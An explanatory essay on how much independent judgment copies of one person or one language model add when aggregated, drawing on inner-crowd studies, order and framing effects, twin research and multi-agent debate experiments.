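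Five guesses still leave a lot to extrapolation. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports a much larger test, based on guessing contests run by a Dutch casino chain. For seven weeks at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess how many small objects were in a giant transparent champagne glass, and the best guesses shared €100,000. The contests produced about 1.2 million guesses, and in each year about 60,000 people guessed more than once.

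Players' guesses improved over the weeks, so van Dolder and van den Assem also averaged each person's guesses in random order to separate the effect of averaging from that of learning. Five guesses from one person were then worth 1.34 to 1.41 people, depending on the sample, and ten were worth 1.43 to 1.49. Extrapolating from five guesses with the formula that has no ceiling would have predicted about 1.8 to 1.9 for ten. Infinitely many guesses would be worth 1.46 to 1.57 people.

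They explain the ceiling by dividing each guess's error into three parts: a bias common to everyone, a lasting personal bias with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise, while averaging guesses from a large crowd also removes the personal biases. One person's endless guesses are therefore as accurate, on average, as single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. This number equals 1/r, where r is the correlation between two of a person's guesses after removing the common bias. In the casino data, personal bias had about twice the variance of noise, which gives an r of about two-thirds and a ceiling of about 1.5 people.

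The correlation formula doesn't depend on this account of where errors come from, because it is arithmetic if r is the average correlation between the guesses. A group can therefore escape the ceiling only if its average correlation keeps falling as it grows. For copies, each new one would have to be less like the existing copies than they are like each other.

Neither kind of crowd removes the bias that its guesses share. In 2015 the geometric mean of the players' guesses, the usual average for guesses of this kind, was 86% above the true number, and about half of the individual guesses were closer. A panel of different people can fail in the same way, so the worked comparison gave its members a correlation of 0.3 instead of zero.

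The contests also provide the best evidence that delay matters. When players entered two guesses at the same moment, the guesses correlated at more than 0.8. The correlation fell with time and levelled off at about 0.5 after several weeks. The part of the correlation that depended on delay halved about every eight days. Even if that part disappeared, an endless series of guesses from one player would be worth only 1.75 to 1.99 people. The players chose when to guess again and could talk to their friends in between, so the delay may not explain the whole drop. But the range includes 1.94, the ceiling that the correlation formula gives for Vul and Pashler's three-week group.

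### Repeated answers from language models

Repeated runs of one language model give another estimate of the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.10 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.591 between different models, so 30 answers from different models would be worth 1.65 independent ones.

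They also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is, to make the models' answers more varied. The spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by only about 1%. This resembles the example of the tired copies, in which extra noise lowered the correlation without removing the shared error.

Mixing different models reduced error when the models were about equally accurate. A mixture of five such models had 6.6% less error than those models' separate teams had on average. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. Kohli likewise found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel, or better, on every set of questions. These results favour using copies of one candidate if she is much more accurate than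 the others and the designer can identify her. However, the results come from groups that weighted every member equally. Most of the models in the estimation study were also small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' extended reasoning.

Adding more models doesn't seem to solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was worth only about two independent votes on three sets of language questions. The figure depends on the panel and the task, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes.

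### When copies have years to diverge

People in the repeated-guess experiments had minutes or weeks between guesses, but a copy might think for years before it answers. The casino players had probably forgotten their earlier guesses after several weeks, and the remaining correlation of 0.5 may have come from lasting habits, such as overlooking the objects in the middle of the glass. If such habits never change, the extra time would hardly matter.

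However, the contests cannot show that these habits are permanent, because each one ran for only seven weeks. A habit that weakened by half every ten years would weaken by less than 1% in that time, so it would look fixed in these data. The players were also living ordinary lives, but one copy of the engineer could spend five years studying hydrology while another studied statistics. Each might then replace the method that led her to misread the record, which is a much bigger change than forgetting an earlier answer.

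One result from language models somewhat supports this possibility. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two judges whose training differed only in its random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They had probably started from the same weights, since they were trained with GRPO, which normally trains an existing model further. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If two copied people diverged that far, the ceiling would be about 2.7 opinions. But this is one pair of models that gave simple verdicts, and random mistakes on close cases could explain part of the difference between them.

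Newly made copies may be more alike than two guesses from one person. Somebody who guesses twice may be more tired the second time, and Vul and Pashler told people to make their second answer different. The answers of two copies in identical rooms, with no randomness, would have a correlation of 1. But copies may also be less alike than two guesses from one person, because a person may remember her first guess and stay close to it, while a copy may never have heard another copy's answer. Herzog and Hertwig, in *Think Twice and Then*, give this memory of the first guess as a reason why one person's errors are unlikely ever to be as independent as those of different people, although instructions to think differently can help.

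The kind of question may matter more than any of this. Estimating the contents of a glass involves a lot of random error, which averaging reduces. Judging whether a dam is safe may depend more on training and on which dangers seem worth checking, and these would differ less between copies. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect personal biases to have more sources in many real decisions than in their contests, which would make a person's repeated judgments worth even less compared with other people's.

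More time would change the panel as well as the copies. If years of separate study lowered the correlation between the excellent judge's copies from 0.8 to 0.5 without making them less accurate, they would beat the original panel at every size. But if the same years lowered the panel's correlation from 0.3 to 0.2, the groups would tie at 11 members and the panel would lead at 12 or more. Panel members who spent years in the same library could instead become more alike. A fair test would therefore measure accuracy and correlation in both groups after deliberation.

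The ceiling applies to averages, but deliberators can do more than average their answers. Suppose the engineer misread the rainfall record by assuming it was in centimetres when it was in inches. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 500 copies notices is about 99%. That copy could point to the heading on the page and correct all the others. In this case the copies are worth far more than 1.25 opinions.

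This works only if the others can recognise the correction. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within teams of the same model by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. This may be partly because rough estimates are harder to check than a heading on a page. Copies also need some chance of finding the mistake. If nothing in the engineer's training would lead her to check the units, running more copies won't help.

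## Starting the copies from different conditions

A designer can start the copies from different conditions to try to make it more likely that one of them notices such a mistake. The conditions could differ by as little as a night's sleep or as much as a whole childhood. Larger differences should produce more varied judgments, but they also preserve less of the person the designer chose to copy.

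### A different day

The smallest change is to let the copies answer on different days or in different moods. Their training, memories and principles stay the same, so they differ mainly in how they react to a question at the time.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this variation by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout so that people would be less likely to notice. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12 to 14% of the time on three controversial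 pairs. The researchers also cite earlier research on whether to sacrifice one person to save several, in which 8 to 20% of participants switched sides when asked again.

People mostly wavered when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a patient, and found that people were less consistent on the controversial pairs when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. So if 86 of the engineer's copies choose one patient and 14 choose the other, the 14 probably haven't noticed anything the 86 missed. If each copy independently has an 86% chance of giving her usual answer, a majority of 11 copies will give it more than 99% of the time. Varying the day keeps the result from depending on one bad moment, but it will seldom lead the group to a new conclusion.

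People's priorities also seem to shift a little. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, models of the same person's different sessions agreed on 80 to 83% of pairs, depending on the type of model, and models of different people agreed on 73 to 78%. Models of an imaginary chooser who followed fixed rules perfectly agreed on about 89%, so imperfect modelling explains only part of the disagreement between one person's sessions. The comparison probably understates how much more people differ from each other than from themselves, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so were less noisy than models of a single session.

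### A different order of reading

Copies could also read the same material in different orders, with some starting with the villagers' memoirs and others with the history of poverty in the city. They would end up with the same information, so only the order could make them differ.

The best-known evidence on such order effects comes from moral dilemmas about runaway trains. In the Switch case, someone saves five people by diverting a boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented such cases in different orders to professional philosophers and others. *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011), an early account of the results, reports that 73% of philosophers rated the two cases morally equivalent when they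 saw them in one order and 54% when they saw them in the other. Among people outside universities, the figures were 68% and 53%.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from order effects, even when they are told to reflect. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). When Switch came first, 24% gave it the same rating as Push, and when Push came first, 45% did. Most of the difference came from Switch, which people judged more harshly after they had condemned the push. Half the participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long,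 but the order affected them just as much. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second, though this comparison covers only 99 people and includes a variant with a trapdoor instead of a push. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later work confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

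These experiments compare groups of people who saw different orders, so they don't show how many individuals would have answered differently in the other order. *Moral framing effects within subjects*, by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, makes this point about research on moral framing in general. The group figures do imply that between 45 − 24 = 21% and 45 + 24 = 69% of people are sensitive to the order, with the upper limit reached if nobody would rate the cases equally in both orders. If the template person is sensitive to the order, the designer can change the copies' verdict by swapping the order of two pages.

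An order effect would do more damage if it changed a copy's principles, because the copy might then apply them to everything it considered later. In the 2012 study, order seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Between 46% and 62% accepted it, depending on the order. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, with 59% accepting the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other. However, which cases philosophers saw did affect their views on whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them at a distance.

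A minute's thought is much shorter than a long deliberation, and copies with years to think might overcome the influence of what they read first. But the ethics specialists had already spent years on such questions, which is some reason to doubt that the copies would.

### A different age, or years apart

The designer could copy the engineer at 30 and again at 60. The older copy knows more about dams after decades of experience, but she may be reluctant to re-examine the ones she approved. The younger copy has less to defend and may not yet have acquired the habit that led to the misreading. The two share their genes and all their experience up to 30. To make the younger copy, the designer would need a recording of the engineer's mind at that age or some way to reconstruct it.

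There is little direct evidence on how much age would matter. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a comparison of twins aged 9 to 75. Before 20, conservatism varied with age and the researchers found no genetic influence, but after 20 identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. One explanation is that young people largely reflect their surroundings and develop more settled attitudes of their own once they leave home. If so, copying the engineer at 16 might reproduce her parents' politics, and the choice between copying her at 30 and at 60 would matter less. But the study compared people of different ages, so it doesn't show how any individual changed.

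Another option is to copy the engineer once, as an adult, and let the copies live apart for years before they deliberate. One might move abroad, another might raise children, and a third might lose her faith.

Identical twins who grew up together and then led separate lives are a rough parallel to such copies. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that in a large Australian sample, such twins' scores for conservatism correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. If the correlation is r, the typical gap between two twins' scores is √(1 − r) times the gap between two people picked at random, so a correlation of 0.60 makes the gap about 63% as large. Part of the twins' gap is noise in the questionnaire, so their real attitudes are probably closer.

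Copies made in adulthood should be more alike than twins are. Twins have had separate brains since before birth, and even in the same house they have different friends, illnesses and teachers. Two copies of the engineer at 40 would start with the same memories, marriage and unfinished arguments. The twin correlation is therefore a reasonable guess at the minimum similarity between copies after a few decades apart. It is a weaker guide to copies who spend centuries in a simulation, since no twins have lived that long.

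### A different upbringing

The largest change would be to start again from the engineer's genes and give each copy a different childhood. The copies could then differ in language, religion, education and early loyalties. They would still share whatever her genes contribute to her temperament and abilities in almost any home.

Bouchard (1990) reports that identical twins raised in separate families were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as identical twins raised together, and associates about 70% of the variation in IQ with genetic differences. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* gives a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism from the same project. If separated twins have nothing in common but their genes, their correlation should also be 0.56, not much below the 0.60 to 0.64 for twins who shared a home. *Missing compared to what*, a review of research on heritability,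 similarly describes twin data that showed no trace of an effect on personality from growing up in the same family. On these measures, then, giving the copies different childhood homes would add little to the variety that a designer could get from giving them separate adult lives.

The IQ result is disputed. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, points out that the study left out its comparison group of fraternal twins also raised apart. Correlations published later for nearly the full sample showed no statistically significant difference between the identical and fraternal pairs. If both kinds of twins are about equally alike in IQ, something other than genes may explain much of the likeness, such as growing up in the same country in the same decades. This matters to a designer because she can vary the copies' country and century while keeping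 their genes the same.

Twins only roughly indicate how copies made at conception would turn out. Separated twins still share a womb, a birthday and usually a culture, and adoptive homes differ much less than the childhoods a designer could simulate. A copy raised in a medieval monastery might differ from the engineer far more than any of the twins in these studies differ from each other. The questionnaires are also crude. Two people can have the same score for conservatism while wanting to conserve different things, and similar scores don't show that they would misread the same rainfall record.

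### One mind and many possible lives

A copy that has lived differently knows what its life is like from the inside. Philosophers had this kind of knowledge in mind when they proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view from which a person could see all her possible lives and choose between them. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable.

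An essay co-written by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 explains Sobel's reasoning and applies it to coherent extrapolated volition. Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, the engineer might have been a farmer in the valley who never thought of leaving. To experience that life as the farmer does, she would have to forget the city, her degree and the other life she would return to.

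Amnesia seems the most promising way around this. The engineer would live one life, forget it, live the next, then recover all her memories and compare the lives. Sobel objects that remembering the farmer's contentment from an engineer's outlook may be very different from feeling it, so she could still misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. Even if it worked, she might come to see her original life as most people would see life after severe brain damage, and advise her original self that death would be better. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

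Copying seems to remove the need for amnesia, because each copy could live one life. The crazy88 essay makes this reply, proposing a parliament of versions of one person, taken from different times and paths, who vote and trade. It argues that this avoids both problems with amnesia. Sobel also objects that a person's idealised views would change over time and leave her with conflicting advisers. The essay answers that voting gives the advisers a way to reach a decision. It concedes that the parliament may still look down on ordinary lives.

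But somebody still has to compare the reports. The farmer says that belonging to one place is worth more than any career, and the engineer objects that the farmer has never had a career. The essay admits that no member has the experience to compare its own life with all the others, so members may misjudge what their lives are worth. A vote produces a decision without supplying that knowledge, and the result depends on how many copies the designer assigned to each life. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, picking members at random could produce what the essay calls "a vote by the mad". Giving the reports to one more copy doesn't help either, because that copy would need the bird's-eye view that Sobel thinks nobody can have.

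A partial remedy is to have some copies live two of the lives, half of them in each order. If those who farmed first and those who built dams first agree about which life is better, their agreement is evidence that doesn't depend on the order. Ten lives make 45 pairs, so 90 copies would cover each pair once in each order. The designer could then combine the comparisons into a ranking, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. If copies who lived the same pair in different orders disagree, one mind probably can't compare those two lives fairly, even if the designer adds more copies.

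How much these gaps matter depends on what the deliberation is for. The crazy88 essay treats the parliament as a way to learn what a person values, so it only has to be more reliable than the alternatives. That isn't enough for a proposal that defines the AI's goal as whatever the copies conclude, because any misjudgment in the comparison becomes part of the goal.

### How far to let the copies diverge

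If a designer makes the copies diverge further, one of them is more likely to see what the engineer missed, but the fact that they are copies of her becomes a weaker reason to trust them.

That reason has two parts, and they weaken in different ways. One is that the designer picked the engineer for her good qualities. If she is two standard deviations above average on some sound measure of fairness, and a copy with a new childhood resembles her only as closely as the twins resembled each other in conservatism, with r at 0.6, then such copies will average:

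0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean

If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation around that average will be √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so only about one in six copies will be as fair as the engineer. An adult copy whose fairness still correlated with hers at 0.95 would have an expected score of 1.9. A designer who wants people with different childhoods would do better to look for other people who are already as fair as the engineer, if she can find and recognise them.

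The other part is authority, because on a value question the copies' conclusion is supposed to be the engineer's own. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the aims by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Rosati doubts that even a fully informed version of someone would have authority over her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains the objection that theories that appeal to such a version identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that her ideals can count among her motives. If that is right, the direction of a copy's change matters as well as its size. A copy that has become the more patient person the engineer always wanted to be may have a better claim to represent her than one that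 has changed less but in a way she would hate.

On factual questions authority hardly matters, so the designer can let the copies diverge for as long as that reduces their shared error. On value questions she needs a limit, and she could base it on how consistently the template person answers the same questions twice. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on more than 2,000 people, participants who repeated 17 judgment tasks matched their earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy on average. If the engineer's copies agree with her about as often as she agrees with herself a few weeks later, they have lost little authority by starting from different conditions. Being copies of her gives them hardly any authority if they agree with her no more often than strangers do. The designer has to choose a level of agreement between these two, and she could reasonably stay near the upper one when the conclusion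 will be hard to reverse.

Besides checking agreement, a designer should check that the copies respond to changes in a question as the engineer does. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that language models given a long record of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the accuracy people achieve when they repeat a survey. Yet the models reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested.

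The designer could instead ask the engineer beforehand which changes she would accept. The engineer might welcome ten years of travel and refuse a childhood in a cult but, as Carlsmith's argument about idealisation implies, her present opinions about reflection could then not be corrected. The designer could reduce this problem by making small changes and letting each generation of copies approve the next, but the changes would accumulate. If each generation's values correlate at 0.98 with those of the one before, and the changes are independent, the correlation with the original after 20 generations is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, close to the figure for twins. The designer should therefore compare each generation with the engineer herself as well as with its predecessor.

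Running many copies from each starting condition helps the designer tell useful variety from noise. If 70 of 100 copies favour the dam whichever book they read first, the other 30 are probably wavering on a close call. If 90 favour it after first reading about poverty in the city and only 50 do after first reading the villagers' memoirs, the order has a real effect, but that doesn't make the difference useful. The philosophers' judgments also moved predictably with order, but this taught nobody anything about the cases they were judging. A difference is more likely to be useful if a copy can point to a consideration that the others overlooked and that changes their minds whichever book they read first. On factual questions, the designer can also check whether the varied group does better on problems with known answers.

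The copies may not be able to make this distinction themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave philosophers disaster scenarios that described either how many people would be saved or how many would die. The odds were the same in both versions, but 32% chose the riskier plan when the wording was about saving people and 79% when it was about deaths. Philosophers who already knew about such framing effects were no less prone to them. Warning the engineer's copies about the order of their reading may therefore do little. The designer should run both orders and compare the results.

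## Giving the copies different roles

A designer can also give each copy a different job without changing its past. One of the engineer's copies could look for ways the dam might fail, another could argue the residents' case, and a third could check the calculations. Roles are easy to assign, and a copy that drops its role at the end of the day is still much like the engineer. But every copy brings the same knowledge to its role, which limits what the group can gain.

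### What a role can change

Someone judging whether a dam is safe thinks of a few considerations, follows them up, and stops when an answer satisfies her, without going through everything she knows about dams. A role can change which considerations she looks for and how long she keeps looking.

Suppose the engineer knows that floating trees can block a spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past a dam. If somebody asks for her general opinion of the plan, she has only a 0.1% chance of thinking of this. A copy whose job is to find a way for the dam to fail has a 30% chance. If n copies think independently and each has a chance p of thinking of the trees, the chance that at least one of them does is:

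1 − (1 − p)^n

For ten copies, this is about 1% without the role and 97% with it. Reaching 97% without the role would take almost 3,600 copies.

This works only for things she already knows. If she has never heard of internal erosion, in which water seeping through an earth dam slowly washes out the soil, no role will remind her of it. A role might lead her to wonder what seepage does, and given enough years she might work it out, but she would be doing new research.

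Missing concepts are harder to notice than missing facts. A copy that speaks for the residents will raise the objections the engineer expects from them. If she thinks of a home as an asset, the copy may demand generous compensation, and nobody in the group will ask whether money is the right thing to offer for a graveyard. Assigning the copy a role also doesn't change its own values.

### Arguing against your own first answer

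In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), the psychologists Herzog and Hertwig tested a very simple role, someone who assumes that her first answer is wrong. In their method, called dialectical bootstrapping, a person makes an estimate, makes a second one from different assumptions, and averages the two.

They asked 101 students in Basel for the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The students didn't know that they would have to answer again. Fifty of them then looked at their first estimates and followed four steps:

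1. Assume that the first estimate is off the mark.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could have been wrong.
3. Work out what these reasons imply, and in particular whether the estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

The other 51 estimated again without further instructions. Averaging a student's two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for those who followed the steps and by 0.3 points for those who only guessed again. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's improved it by 7.1 points, so arguing with themselves gave students a little over half the benefit of asking somebody else. Among the 50 students who followed the steps, the average was more accurate than the first estimate for 36 and less accurate for 12.

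The method works mainly by putting the second estimate on the other side of the truth. If the true value is 100 and the two estimates are 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. If the estimates are 110 and 80, the average is 95, and most of the error cancels out. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth in 7.9% of cases when students guessed again, 13.6% when they followed the steps, and 17.6% when the second estimate came from another student.

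These percentages give a rough idea of how correlated the errors were. If two errors follow bell curves centred on zero and have correlation r, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π. The three rates then correspond to correlations of about 0.97, 0.91 and 0.85. By this measure, following the steps took a student about halfway from repeating herself to consulting someone else. The last figure also suggests that the students shared most of their errors about history, so even a second opinion from another student was not very independent.

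White and Antonakis disputed the result. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) explain in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the disagreement was about how to measure the gain. They had taken each student's median improvement over the 40 questions. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, whereas those who followed the special instructions did so only 1% of the time. Every repeated answer counts as no improvement, which pulls the median towards zero. When White and Antonakis used a measure that repeated answers didn't affect, the special instructions had no advantage.

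Herzog and Hertwig replied that people are reluctant to change their answers, so a measure of accuracy should reflect this. But they accepted that the advantage of the four steps depends on the measure. Both sides agreed that averaging two of a person's estimates helps.

This dispute matters less for copies, because the steps could be useful even if they only stop people from repeating themselves. Without them, a second copy in an identical room would repeat the first copy's answer every time. But if that is their only benefit, varying the copies' day or mood could work as well, and the reasons the copies think of would add nothing.

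### Imagining someone who disagrees

A person can make a second guess by asking what somebody else would say, instead of assuming that she is wrong. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to make their second guess as a friend they often disagree with. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, averaging this guess with the first was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, the researchers' own account for general readers, adds that imagining a friend who usually agrees was no better than guessing again. Imagining a disagreeing friend seems to have helped because people were willing to consider answers further from their first one.

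*Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, a commentary on these experiments, argues that the benefit was not real. The original analysis did not account for the possibility that the instruction helps on some questions and hurts on others. If a study happens to include several questions where it helps, thousands of participants can make the benefit look certain, even though another set of questions might show none. The benefit disappeared in a model that accounted for this variation between questions.

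*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, a later paper, may reconcile the two results. It reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,884 participants, in which the disagreeing friend helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

Arithmetic from Herzog and Hertwig's 2009 paper explains why this might happen. Suppose the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 110, an error of 10. Averaging the two estimates improves on the first if the second lies between 70 and 110. In general, the second estimate can be off by up to three times as much as the first if it falls on the other side of the truth, but it must be closer than the first if it falls on the same side. The helpful range is therefore four times as wide as the first error. On a hard question the first error is usually large, so a contrary guess has a wide range to land in. On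 an easy question the error is small, and a contrary guess will probably overshoot.

The method also fails when the correct answer is near the end of a scale. Van de Calseyde and Efendić asked what percentage of American adults own a cell phone. The answer was 95%, and people who imagined a disagreeing friend ended up with worse averages. Someone who first guessed 90% could improve on that only with a second guess above 90%, but a friend who disagreed would probably say something much lower.

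A designer could therefore assign contrary roles only on hard questions, but would need a way to identify them. Measuring how much the copies' answers vary before roles are assigned fails when the designer most needs it, because the copies can all make the same mistake. If every copy misreads the rainfall record in the same way, they will all give the same confident answer and the question will look easy.

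The danger of overshooting also comes partly from averaging a contrary copy's estimate into the group's answer. The group could instead ignore the estimate and keep any good reasons that copy found. Whether this works depends on how the other copies respond to one that was told to disagree.

### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

The usual way to bring disagreement into a group that agrees is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the preferred plan. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that a devil's advocate is much less effective than a person who really disagrees.

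Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two of these experiments. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. All of them favoured a low sum, under $150,000. The experimenters wrote all the messages that each participant received. In some groups, another member appeared to argue for a high sum, either because that was her opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She used the same words in both cases.

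Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the view they already held, almost the opposite of the technique's purpose.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew what she really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed in the same prepared comments each time. In one version nobody knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, in another she was known to disagree with her own arguments, and in a third she was known to believe them. None of these versions increased the number or quality of solutions that people proposed afterwards. Only a sincere dissenter, whom the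 experimenter had not asked to play devil's advocate, had that effect.

The magazine article suggests that people argue differently with someone playing a part, because they cannot change her mind. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

The experiments also measured only how the audience reacted, because the arguments came from a script. They could not show whether being assigned to attack a plan leads a person to find arguments she would otherwise have missed. Herzog and Hertwig's students, by contrast, had to think of their own reasons why they might be wrong. The two lines of research are therefore compatible, since a role may help the copy that plays it find new arguments but make the other copies less willing to take them seriously.

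Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes a practice that relies on the first of these effects. After an investment team chooses a stock, it must spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, then answer questions about them. The interviewee thinks this comes close to having a real dissenter. The claim isn't based on an experiment, but it suggests that the people who made the decision should write the case against it themselves instead of listening to someone else perform it.

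The audience's reaction could be a bigger problem for copies than for ordinary committees. Each copy knows that the others started with her opinions, so if one attacks the dam, the natural explanation is that the designer told her to. The designer could hide the assignments, but that would mislead the people whose judgment the process depends on. Alternatively, the designer could have every copy write against the plan for a week, so that there would be no audience. A copy who really changed her mind that week would then be a sincere dissenter.

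### Language models with roles

Computer scientists have run the closest available test, using copies of one language model instead of copies of one person. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of the method in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and warned that comparisons between the studies are often unreliable, because each debate involves about a dozen design choices that researchers may leave unstated.

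The most careful test of roles is *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). It used 23 freely available models with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In the standard debate, three copies of a model each answered in three rounds, giving nine answers in total. To match that number, the second method took a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. The third method was a debate in which each of the three copies had a different persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

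| Questions | One answer | Debate | Nine answers and a vote | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate was better than a single answer, but voting on nine separate answers worked just as well as debate and required less than a third as much text processing. Giving the copies personas removed more than half of the benefit of debate.

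Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the personas did harm because such different characters could not understand each other. For each model, they built teams ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. The nearly identical personas did the most damage, lowering scores by 4.3 points on school maths, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common sense compared with debate without personas. The most varied teams did somewhat better than the nearly identical ones, by 2.9 points on academic questions. So the harm came from having a persona at all, and variety reduced it slightly.

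Making the personas more different also had no effect on how often the models' first answers disagreed. This fits the idea that a role cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. For example, a model that doesn't know which element has the highest melting point still won't know when assigned the role of a Zen master.

Roles that come with a different method may do more. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and eight other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It compared ordinary debate with two other kinds. In one, a model had to act as devil's advocate against another. In the other, the copies used different methods, such as reasoning step by step or writing a short program.

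On text questions, the devil's advocate debate had the lowest average score of any method with all five models tested. Llama 3.1 8B was right 38.2% of the time with the debate, compared with 51.0% when it simply answered. Giving the copies different reasoning methods also did worse on text than a single direct answer. But on questions about images, this approach had the highest average score with all five models, though sometimes by a very small margin. Li and colleagues suggest that different approaches can pick up more in a picture than in a short text question. If so, roles should help most when the copies have a lot of material that nobody has examined properly, such as the plans for a dam.

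### How roles and right answers get lost

A copy with a useful role also has to keep it while the others argue. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, studied this using tasks with no single right answer, such as proposing scientific ideas or writing a persuasive essay. Five copies of a model discussed each task for two rounds, and a judge picked one of their answers. The main experiments used models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and further tests used models with 3 and 32 billion.

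Giving the copies professional personas, such as economist, lawyer and doctor, made their first answers more varied, but the variety then shrank about as fast as it did among copies without personas. Two changes slowed the decline. One gave each copy a lasting way of thinking, such as reasoning by analogy or from emotion, and reminded it of this every round. The other showed each copy only the two answers that differed most from its own.

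With both changes, the final answers from separate debates were about a quarter more varied than those from ordinary debate, and about as good. The debates also produced better work than picking the best of five separate answers, unlike in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. This may be because criticism can keep improving an essay but not a multiple-choice answer, though the debaters also had more chances to write.

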